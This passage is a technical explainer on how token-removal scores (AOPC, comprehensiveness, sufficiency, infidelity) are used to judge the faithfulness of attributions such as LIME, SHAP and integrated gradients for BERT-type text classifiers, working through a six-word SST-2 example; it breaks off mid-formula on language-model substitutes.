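# Measuring the interpretability of neural text classifiers by removing tokens

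## Text classifiers, token attributions and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review positive or negative, or an online comment toxic or harmless. Most classifiers in recent research are neural networks with a hundred million or more numerical parameters set during training, and nobody can tell by reading these parameters why a particular review was labeled positive. Researchers have therefore built tools to explain individual predictions. The most common kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which gives each word or piece of a word a numerical score for how much it contributed to the prediction.

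Attributions can be wrong. One check is to remove the words with the highest attributions and run the classifier again. The attribution seems to have found the words that mattered if the prediction changes a lot, and to have missed them if it barely changes. A *removal score* is any number this procedure produces. Researchers first used removal scores to check explanations. Some later used them to compare classifiers, treating those with higher scores as more "interpretable". Most of the dispute is about this second use.

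### From a sentence to class probabilities

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) ran the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" through a sentiment classifier, which gave the positive class a probability of 99.1 per cent. The phrase comes from a positive review in SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences.

To get there, a tokenizer first cuts the phrase into *tokens*, the discrete units that a language model reads. The six words here each stay whole, though a rarer word would come apart into several pieces. The tokenizer also adds special marker tokens at the start and the end. A lookup table then swaps each token for an *embedding*, a vector of 768 numbers in the standard-sized models. Next come the layers of the network, typically twelve, in a design called the Transformer. Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in a weighted sum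 of the other tokens' vectors (this is *self-attention*), so that after a few layers the vector for "words" also depends on "solemn" and "beautiful". At the top, a small classification layer takes the vector of the start marker, which by now carries information about the whole phrase, and turns it into one raw score $z$ per class. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities:

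$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, a probability of 99.1 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 4.7 between the raw scores. Softmax is very flat in this range, so if the gap shrinks by one point, to 3.7, the probability only falls to 97.6 per cent.

Most of the studies on removal scores use two networks of this type, BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019). Both are *encoders*, which can use the tokens on both sides of each token to represent it. Their developers pretrained them by masked language modelling, hiding some tokens in ordinary text and training the network to fill them in. To build a classifier, researchers then add the classification layer and train the whole network a little further on labelled examples. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text.

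A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, can also classify text. Such a model is a *decoder*, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods). To classify a review, one writes a prompt containing the review, followed by something like "The sentiment of this review is", and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. This requires no extra layer or training, but the class probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the review.

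### Four ways to compute an attribution

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. It removes one token, runs the classifier again, and records the fall in the probability of the predicted class, then restores the token and moves on to the next. A negative attribution marks a token whose removal raises that probability. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words and phrases, and also to single dimensions of word vectors and to units inside the network. In the example phrase, deleting "beautiful" lowers the positive probability from 99.1 to 98.6 per cent, so its attribution is half a percentage point. Crothers and colleagues also tried replacing the word with the tokenizer's stand-in for unknown words, which lowered the probability to 97.6 per cent and so gave an attribution three times as large for the same word and classifier.

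*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly removes many randomly chosen words at once from a text. It represents each copy as a row of ones and zeros (word present, word absent) and records the classifier's output. It then fits a linear model to predict the outputs from these rows, counting copies closer to the original more heavily and limiting how many words can have a non-zero weight. The model's weights are used as the attribution. Six words allow only 64 patterns of presence and absence, but a film review of a few hundred words allows far too many to test, so LIME uses a sample, often of 1,000 to 5,000 copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the original text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

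SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where the question is how to divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. Imagine adding the tokens back to an empty text one at a time, and crediting each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival. Reading Crothers and colleagues' figures backwards gives one such order: "solemn" arrives before "images" and "beautiful", and gets 24.7 percentage points, while the other two get 1.2 and 1.5. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, average over all possible orders, of which six tokens have 720. With $F$ the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, token $i$ receives its Shapley value

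$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The exact sum for Shapley values is infeasible to compute for long texts, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression recovers these values if one changes the weights on the copies with tokens removed. For six tokens, a copy with one or five tokens left must count six times as much as a copy with three. LIME's own weights instead shrink as more tokens are removed. When the classifier cannot accept a text with missing tokens, Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the tokens that are present, which they approximate in practice.

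*Integrated gradients* needs no removal of whole tokens. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly, and on its own it makes a poor attribution, because a confident classifier sits on a plateau where nothing changes much. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by starting from a *baseline* input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, moving in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averaging the gradients along the way:

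$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's output and $x_i$ is one coordinate of one embedding, so a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its 768 coordinates. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral well enough.

Integrated gradients requires a baseline input $x'$. The attributions for an input $x$ always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so each one describes part of the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. They also advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, which is awkward for a two-class sentiment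 model. Crothers and colleagues' classifier, for example, gave the single word "words" a 94.6 per cent probability of being positive. If the zero baseline scored similarly, the attributions for the six tokens in the example would add up to less than five percentage points.

These methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Mathematical arguments have not settled the choice. The researchers who introduced SHAP and those who introduced integrated gradients each claimed to prove that their method is the only one with certain attractive properties, but the properties differ. *Four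 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and offers four new characterizations. People who want to choose between attributions therefore turn to tests.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for conflating two properties of explanations. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attribution that highlights "beautiful" in a positive review is plausible even if the classifier actually responded to the length of the sentence.

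Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also invent an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they could infer from the highlighted content words that the classifier was right, even though every explanation would be false. User performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Human judgement of the explanations isn't evidence either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human-provided correct labels kept out of the evaluation, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should be just as faithful as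 an explanation of a right one.

Removal scores look attractive by these standards because they don't depend on human opinion. They do assume that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but deliberately don't endorse it. If "beautiful" and "images" only matter together, a list with one number per token cannot show that, and it becomes unclear what a test of the list measures.

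In the same essay, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone will always find a counterexample. They would rather grade faithfulness by degree, perhaps for a particular model and task, or for a region of inputs or even a single input. LIME, for example, could then be more faithful on one classifier than on another. Such a result would describe LIME and the classifier together, but people have found it easy to treat it as describing the classifier alone.

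### Explanations, methods and models

A removal score of 30 can rate a single explanation, an explanation method or a model. For a single explanation, it means that the token attributions for one sentence picked out tokens the classifier depended on. To compare explanation methods, one can run both LIME and integrated gradients over the same thousand sentences with the same classifier and see which gets the higher average score. To compare models, one can keep LIME fixed and swap one classifier for another.

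The arithmetic is identical in all three cases, which probably made it easy to slip from one to the next. But comparing methods is safer than comparing models. When two methods explain the same classifier, any quirk in how it responds to text with tokens removed is common to both. Two classifiers may respond differently to such text, and that difference affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given up on empirical tests in 2017 because they could find none that separated the effects of damaging the input, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

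*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) explicitly moves from explanations to models, treating interpretability as "an intrinsic property" of a network. Chen and Ji trained classifiers with an extra layer that learns to suppress irrelevant words, and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same architecture. They used AOPC, which averages the fall in the predicted class's probability as the top-ranked words are removed. They describe AOPC as a measure of how faithful explanations are, but use it to measure how interpretable the model is. On SST-2, with LIME choosing the words, their training raised BERT's AOPC from 35.89 to 46.87 percentage points. However, their motivating examples concern what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, since Chen and Ji argue that the better model's explanations are easier to understand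 because they highlight sentiment words such as "clever".

Chen and Ji's claim at least stayed within one architecture at a time. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, went further, more or less in passing. Their subject was adversarial training, in which one adds to the training data sentences whose words an attack has swapped for synonyms in order to fool the classifier. To see whether this also helped interpretability, they took 1,000 test texts from each of three review collections, ran LIME with 1,000 damaged copies per text, and computed AOPC over the removal of up to ten words. Adversarial training raised BERT's score on all three collections, by between 0.4 and 3 points. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa was on another scale. Without adversarial training, the two compared as follows (all figures in per cent or percentage points):

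| Reviews | BERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | BERT AOPC | RoBERTa AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97 | 95.26 | 7.78 | 0.35 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40 | 87.52 | 33.43 | 0.01 |
| Yelp | 96.34 | 97.26 | 12.78 | −1.09 |

RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT in every row of the table. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest barely changed RoBERTa's confidence, and on Yelp its confidence rose slightly. Yoo and Qi suggested that "RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT". Crothers and colleagues later disputed this interpretation.

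When Yoo and Qi trained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes with extra examples made by translating reviews into German and back, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.40 to 85.65 per cent, but AOPC dropped from 33.43 to 0.39. The 0.39 may be a misprint. If it isn't, either the paraphrased reviews removed nearly all of BERT's interpretability or AOPC was measuring something else.

A score near zero has several possible causes. LIME may have failed to pick the words RoBERTa relies on. RoBERTa may draw on so many words that losing ten makes no difference, which some people would call robustness. Or RoBERTa may tend to keep its answer when parts of a text are missing, regardless of which parts they are. Yoo and Qi's figures are compatible with any of these explanations, so it is unclear whether such a score can rate a model at all.

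## How a score is computed by removing tokens

All removal scores are based on the same loop. An evaluator runs the classifier on the full text and records the predicted class and its probability. The evaluator then computes each token's attribution for that class and removes the tokens one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, rerunning the classifier after each removal. Removed tokens stay out, whereas occlusion would put each one back before removing the next. When a stopping rule applies, the evaluator summarises the recorded outputs in one number. The score is the average of that number over many texts.

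Gradient methods produce 768 numbers per token, which must be reduced to one before the tokens can be sorted. One way is to multiply each number by the matching coordinate of the token's embedding and add up the products, which gives a signed score. Another is to take the length of the vector, but this discards the sign, so a token that counts against the predicted class can end up at the top of the list. Zafar, Donini and colleagues nevertheless found in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) that the length gave much better removal scores in most of their cases, and they used it throughout.

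### A phrase with its words removed one by one

Crothers and colleagues ran the loop on "The beautiful images and solemn words", with integrated gradients supplying the order. They did it twice, once replacing each removed word with the tokenizer's unknown-word token and once deleting it. The probability of the positive class, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Words removed so far | Replaced | Deleted |
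|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

In both columns, the probability is lowest after the third removal and then rises again. The classifier never predicts the negative class.

### Fidelity

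The simplest summary counts how many tokens one has to remove before the predicted class changes. If text $k$ has $N_k$ tokens and its class changes after $C_k$ removals, then over $K$ texts

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

A ten-token text whose class changes after two removals contributes 0.8. Crothers and colleagues chose this measure because it is simple and has no settings to fix in advance.

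The phrase in the table is a non-flipping input, meaning that its class never changes. The formula treats it as if all six tokens had to be removed, so it contributes zero, the worst possible value. Although the ranking put "beautiful" first, a ranking that started with "The" could not have scored lower. The maximum contribution also depends on the text's length. If the class changes after one removal, a six-token text contributes 0.83 and a hundred-token text contributes 0.99.

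### AOPC

AOPC, the score that Chen and Ji and Yoo and Qi reported, stands for the area over the perturbation curve. It doesn't require the class to change, only a number of removals $L$ fixed in advance. With $f(x)$ for the predicted class's probability on the full text and $f(x_{\setminus 1..k})$ for its value once the top $k$ tokens are gone, the version that Crothers and colleagues print is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k}) \right\rangle$$

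where the angle brackets stand for the average over all texts.

When words in the phrase are replaced, the five falls are 1.5, 2.7, 27.4, 13.1 and 4.3 percentage points. They add up to 49.0, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of about 8.2. When the words are deleted instead, the falls are 0.5, 2.7, 11.1, 4.9 and 4.5 points, and the AOPC is about 4.0. The classifier, phrase and ranking are the same in both cases, so replacing words rather than deleting them doubles the score.

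The sum has $L$ terms but is divided by $L+1$ because the untouched text counts as the first point on the curve, where the fall is zero by definition. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) instead remove all $N$ tokens and divide by $N$. Dividing the five falls above by five rather than six would give 9.8 and 4.7. If every text in a study has the same $L$, the choice of divisor only rescales the results, but it can mislead anyone comparing scores from two papers. Removing all the tokens also means that every ranking ends with the same empty text, so the last term in the sum, one of six in a six-token text, is the same for a good attribution and a bad one.

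The choice of $L$ has a larger effect. Stopping after two removals gives the phrase an AOPC of 1.4 with replacement and 1.1 with deletion, so the two scores are close. Stopping after three gives 7.9 with replacement and 3.6 with deletion.

Studies also differ in which output they track. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either the class's probability or its logit, the raw score before softmax. The two can give different results because softmax is nearly flat close to 100 per cent. After three replacements in the phrase, the probability has fallen by 27.4 points, and removing "beautiful" accounts for only 1.5 of them, or about 5 per cent. Over the same three steps, the gap between the logits shrinks from 4.7 to 0.9, and removing "beautiful" accounts for about 26 per cent of that decrease. Measuring probability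 therefore attributes nearly all of the drop to whichever word is removed after the classifier has left this flat region.

Some studies measure the change in the probability of the correct class instead of the predicted one. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes its scores this way. Both choices give the same score when the classifier is right. When a two-class model is wrong, removing the words that misled it raises the probability of the correct class, so a good explanation of the mistake gets a negative score. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for correct labels to be kept out of the evaluation because of this problem.

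### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a set of passages or tokens a *rationale*. To test whether a model relied on a rationale $R$, they proposed two measurements:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

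Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale, the tokens meant to explain the prediction, is removed. Higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept, and lower is better, which is confusing given the name. Both can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident in the class after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

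The comprehensiveness of a set of tokens is also the sufficiency of the remaining tokens, since removing one set means keeping the other. Deleting the five top-ranked words from the phrase leaves "words" and lowers the probability by 4.5 points. That is a poor comprehensiveness score for the five deleted words, but it looks like a good sufficiency score for "words", even though integrated gradients ranked that word last. If a model gives a confident answer to almost any input, almost any rationale will look sufficient.

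An attribution is a list of numbers rather than a set, so something has to convert it. DeYoung and colleagues first take as many top tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. Because this fixes a single cut-off, they also average over five, removing (or keeping) the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They call this average AOPC as well:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_k})$$

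Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five cut-offs, or bins, and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to and including bin $k$. Percentages make long and short documents comparable, and running the classifier five times per text takes little compute, but the scheme suits long documents better. In a six-word phrase, each of the first three bins covers less than one word, so the score depends on how the bins are rounded. With deletion, the phrase's binned comprehensiveness is about 2.6 points if they are rounded up and 2.0 if they are rounded to the nearest whole word.

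For comprehensiveness, bin zero ($k=0$) removes nothing and contributes a fall of zero. DeYoung and colleagues define the sufficiency version "analogously". Taken literally, this means that bin zero keeps nothing and contributes the fall on an empty text. That fall is the same for every attribution, so it can affect which of two classifiers scores better, but not which of two attribution methods scores better on a given classifier.

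*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) uses other cut-offs, giving scores for the top 1, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of tokens. The score at 100 per cent is the same for every ranking. Edin and colleagues use no bins and define sufficiency as ordinary AOPC with the lowest-ranked tokens removed first, so the best possible sufficiency score for a text is also its worst possible comprehensiveness score.

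The figures below, from DeYoung and colleagues, give an idea of typical values. They are binned scores in percentage points for BERT-based classifiers. Movie reviews average 774 tokens, and e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other, averages 16.

| Dataset | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
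| Movie reviews | LIME | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| Movie reviews | random | 5.8 | 33.0 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 43.7 | 38.9 |
| e-SNLI | random | 8.1 | 48.7 |

LIME beats a random ranking in every comparison, which is some evidence that the scores measure something real. But a random ranking doesn't score zero, so a comprehensiveness of 6 on movie reviews would mean very little. On e-SNLI, LIME has the best comprehensiveness in the table but poor sufficiency, probably because the inputs are so short. Keeping the top 20 per cent of 16 tokens leaves about three, and few classifiers could judge a pair of sentences from three words, however well chosen.

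### Removing parts of embeddings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution only to decide which tokens to remove and which to keep. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) gives the example of two methods that get the same score because both rank "like" and "movie" as the top two tokens, even though they rank them in opposite order.

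*Soft comprehensiveness* and *soft sufficiency* instead erase part of every token, with no cut-offs to choose. Both randomly keep each coordinate of a token's embedding or set it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps a coordinate with probability $1-a_i$, where $a_i$ is the token's attribution, so a token with an attribution of 0.75 loses about 576 of its 768 coordinates. Soft sufficiency keeps a coordinate with probability $a_i$, so important tokens stay mostly intact.

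Zhao and Aletras then normalise both scores. Write $D(x') = \max(0,\, f(x) - f(x'))$ for the fall in probability on a damaged input $x'$, and $x_0$ for the text with all embeddings set to zero. Their formulas simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(x'_{1-a})}{D(x_0)} \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(x'_{a})}{D(x_0)}$$

where the subscript on $x'$ gives the probability of keeping a coordinate. The maximum with zero means that an erasure which raises the probability counts as no change, whereas DeYoung and colleagues keep the negative value. Dividing by $D(x_0)$ expresses each fall as a share of what happens when one blanks out the whole text. This works if blanking does the most damage. Suppose again that a blank input scored the same 94.6 per cent as the single word "words". Then $D(x_0)$ would be 4.5 points, and the fall of 11.1 points from deleting three words would give a normalised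 (hard) comprehensiveness of about 2.5, on a scale where blanking everything counts as 1. If a blank input scored higher than the full text, the formula would divide by zero.

The soft scores also depend on the scale of the attributions, which must lie between 0 and 1 because they are used as probabilities. If an attribution gives every token a 1, soft comprehensiveness erases everything and soft sufficiency erases nothing, so both scores are a perfect 1 even though the attribution contains no information. These scores therefore need a fixed rule for rescaling attributions. One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may illustrate the problem. On a news story about the American softball team, hard comprehensiveness was nearly the same for integrated gradients (0.186) and random numbers (0.194), while soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and 0.003. A difference in overall scale could produce that gap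 even if neither method ranked the tokens better.

The main evidence for the soft scores is a test on four datasets with five attribution methods, which counts how often a real attribution scores better than a random one. This happened in 52.9 per cent of cases with soft comprehensiveness, compared with 39.4 per cent with the hard version, and in 46.2 per cent with soft sufficiency, compared with 34.9 per cent with the hard version. The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ties, which count as failures, may explain part of the shortfall in the other three.

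Later papers have adopted the soft scores but disagree on whether higher soft sufficiency is better. Zhao and Aletras define it so that better explanations score higher, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention. *ReAGent* (2024) applies the formulas unchanged to generative language models, and *Noiser* (2025) adds the two soft scores together, which only makes sense if higher is better for both. But Dhaini and colleagues invert soft sufficiency before combining it with other scores, and Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, mark it as lower-is-better. Either they computed a different quantity from the one Zhao and Aletras define, or they misinterpreted which direction is better.

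### Two measures called infidelity

"Infidelity" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Zafar and colleagues use it for the percentage of tokens one must remove before the predicted class changes, which is one minus fidelity as defined above. For BERT on SST-2, average infidelity was 22 per cent with SHAP, 38 per cent with integrated gradients and 61 per cent with a random ranking. They preferred this measure to areas under curves because it is simpler.

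Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the word for a squared prediction error:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

$\Phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. With each word coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, $I$ marks the removed words and $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the sum of their attributions. Suppose an attribution gives "beautiful" 0.5 points, "images" 2 and "solemn" 8. It predicts that removing all three will lower the probability by 10.5 points. Deleting the words lowers it by 11.1 points, for a squared error of 0.36, while replacing them lowers it by 27.4, for a squared error of about 286.

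Zafar and colleagues' infidelity is easy to confuse with Yeh and colleagues' infidelity because lower is better for both. Doubling every attribution changes Yeh and colleagues' measure, which depends on the size of the attributions, but not Zafar and colleagues', which depends on their order. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity also depends heavily on the distribution of $I$. They prove that occlusion, Shapley values and plain gradients each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of that distribution. Shanklin and colleagues show that Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Confusingly, some researchers call comprehensiveness and sufficiency "fidelity metrics", as Zhao and Aletras note.

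### What the procedure assumes

Reading a removal score as a measure of faithfulness requires assumptions that the six-word phrase already strains.

Removal should only take information away. After the third replacement in the table, the classifier gives the phrase a 71.7 per cent chance of being positive. Removing "The" and "and" then raises this to 94.8 per cent. These two words are unlikely to have been evidence of a bad review. The classifier probably predicts "positive" with high confidence for a nearly empty text, and the last removals move the prediction back towards that default. Removal can also add something, because the classifier responds to the unknown-word tokens that replace the removed words. Replacing "solemn" with such a token lowers the probability by 24.7 points, while deleting the word lowers it by 8.4.

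Using the score also means assuming that the tokens' effects can be measured one after another. But the 24.7 points for "solemn" apply to one particular order of removal, much as contributions in SHAP depend on the order of arrival. Zafar and colleagues point to redundancy as a common case where the assumption fails. If several words in a review praise the film, removing the first few may barely change the classifier's output because the others still express the praise. The attribution then gets a low score even if it correctly identified all those words.

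Finally, the classifier's output on damaged text has to be evidence of how it handled the original. Zhao and Aletras doubt that a model reaches its prediction on a corrupted sentence by the same reasoning as on the full one, and Crothers and colleagues warn that outputs on texts of a few tokens are hard to predict. Such texts contribute a large part of the score. When words in the example phrase are replaced, the two steps at which four or five of the six words are missing supply 17.4 of the 49.0 points in the AOPC sum. When words are deleted, those steps supply 9.4 of 23.7. DeYoung and colleagues' bins stop at half the tokens, which avoids the most damaged texts for comprehensiveness but not for sufficiency, where keeping the top 1 per cent of tokens means removing the other 99.

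## What takes the place of a removed token

A classifier needs a complete input, so anyone who removes a token has to decide what the classifier receives instead. Silence is a natural choice for a sound recording, and a photograph can be faded gradually and still be a photograph. Text has no equivalent because tokens are discrete. The vocabulary has nothing halfway between "solemn" and "sad", and no ordinary word in it means that a word is absent.

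Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, write a token's attribution as $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. They point out that the second term has no exact definition, because $x_{\setminus i}$ is an incomplete text, and can only be approximated with a complete one. The choice of text matters, since the AOPC of the phrase from Crothers and colleagues doubled when the unknown-word token replaced the removed words.

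Deleting the token at least leaves a text made of real words, but it moves every later token one place to the left. BERT and RoBERTa add a position vector to each token's embedding, so deleting the first word of a hundred-word review changes the first layer's input for each of the other ninety-nine words.

Deletion often breaks the grammar too. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that labels any ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which it labels negative. Many words in a positive review would get high attributions, regardless of their meaning, because deleting them breaks the grammar. In a negative review, deletions would change nothing, so the words would get attributions of zero. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) describes this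 problem as especially serious for language, because models have learned more and more about syntax.

### Placeholders and blocked attention

The alternatives to deletion keep the other tokens in place, but most of them produce inputs that the classifier has rarely or never met:

| What replaces the token | Later tokens | Familiarity to a BERT-type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | shift | real words, often in broken sentences |
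| Unknown-word token (UNK) | stay | rare, since the tokenizer splits rare words into pieces |
| Mask token (MASK) | stay | common in pretraining, absent while learning the task |
| Padding token (PAD) | stay | normal only at the edge of a text |
| Zero vector | stay | never met |
| Blocked attention | stay | normal only for padding |
| Word sampled from a language model | stay | close to ordinary text if the language model is good |

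BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing many mask tokens, which is a reason to use the mask token as the replacement. But this pretraining also trained them to predict the hidden word from its neighbours, so the classifier may partly reconstruct the removed word. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left the mask token out of their experiments for a different reason: it never appears while the classifier learns its task.

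Kim and colleagues tested the padding token, which normally fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with padding lowers the positive probability from 97.9 to 89.0 per cent. On the log-odds scale they use, this is nearly half the distance from the original prediction to 50 per cent. A comma is unlikely to carry that much sentiment. They attribute the drop to a tendency of neural networks to become less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

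Kim and colleagues call replacing a token with padding "zero erasure" because padding is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary. This differs from setting the token's embedding to a vector of zeros, which integrated gradients uses as a baseline and Zhao and Aletras use as a blank text. Even a zeroed embedding is not quite blank, since BERT normally still adds the position vector to it.

Blocking attention leaves the token in place but excludes it from the other tokens' weighted sums. This adds no new word to the text, but the network has only learned to skip tokens at the edge of a text, not in the middle of a sentence.

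### Substitutes from a language model

Instead of leaving a visible gap, one can fill it with words that might plausibly have stood there. Kim and colleagues average the classifier's output over such words, a procedure they call input marginalization:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in V} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{\setminus i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

$V$ is the vocabulary and $\tilde{x}_i$ is a candidate word. The first factor is the classifier's output with the candidate in the gap. The second is the likelihood BERT assigns to the candidate in its original task of predicting masked words. In the example, BERT gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002 as a replacement for the second comma. The classifier gives "clearly not great fun" a positive probability of only 45.7 per cent, but because of its low likelihood, "not" lowers the average by a tenth of a percentage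 point.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so summing over every possible replacement would require 30,522 runs of the classifier for each token in the text. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a likelihood below one in 100,000. This leaves 791 candidates on average, and the resulting attributions have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. The shortcut helps less with removal scores, which take out many tokens at once. Two gaps with 791 candidates each already give about 626,000 combinations.

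Kim and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that marginalization works better than a placeholder. The first is that words human annotators had tagged as neutral received an average attribution of 0.053 with marginalization and 0.175 with padding, over 500 explanations. This result measures agreement with people, so it supports the plausibility of the explanations more than their faithfulness. The second is a removal test on 700 sentences from SST-2, scored by the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Marginalization scored 0.497, the unknown-word token 0.517 and padding 0.528. But the test fills the gaps with words sampled from BERT, which probably favours attributions computed with BERT's words.

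Harbecke and Alt independently developed almost the same method, drawing 100 substitutes per word. In one example, RoBERTa correctly classified the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. BERT's substitutes for "forced" included "warm", "cold" and "beautiful". RoBERTa remained highly confident that the review was negative when "cold" replaced "forced", but the negative probability fell below 0.1 per cent when "warm" did. Resampling therefore gave "forced" a high attribution, revealing a sensitivity that deletion and the unknown-word token had missed. However, "warm" is praise rather than the absence of "forced", so the attribution compares "forced" with the words that usually appear in its place.

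Deletion and resampling give considerably different explanations. Harbecke and Alt computed the correlation between the two sets of attributions for each sentence and averaged the results. The average was 0.60 on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to e-SNLI, and 0.52 on SST-2. It was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The low value for CoLA makes sense because deleting a word from a grammatical sentence often changes the correct answer. On all three tasks, resampling agreed slightly less with replacement by the unknown-word token than with deletion. Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test for explanations exists.

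A language model that fills gaps well can also undo the removal. Let $q$ be the probability that it gives to the original token. The original token is one of the candidates, and putting it back changes nothing, so the attribution is

$$f(x) - \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(\tilde{x}_i, x_{\setminus i}) = (1-q)\,\bigl[f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\bigr]$$

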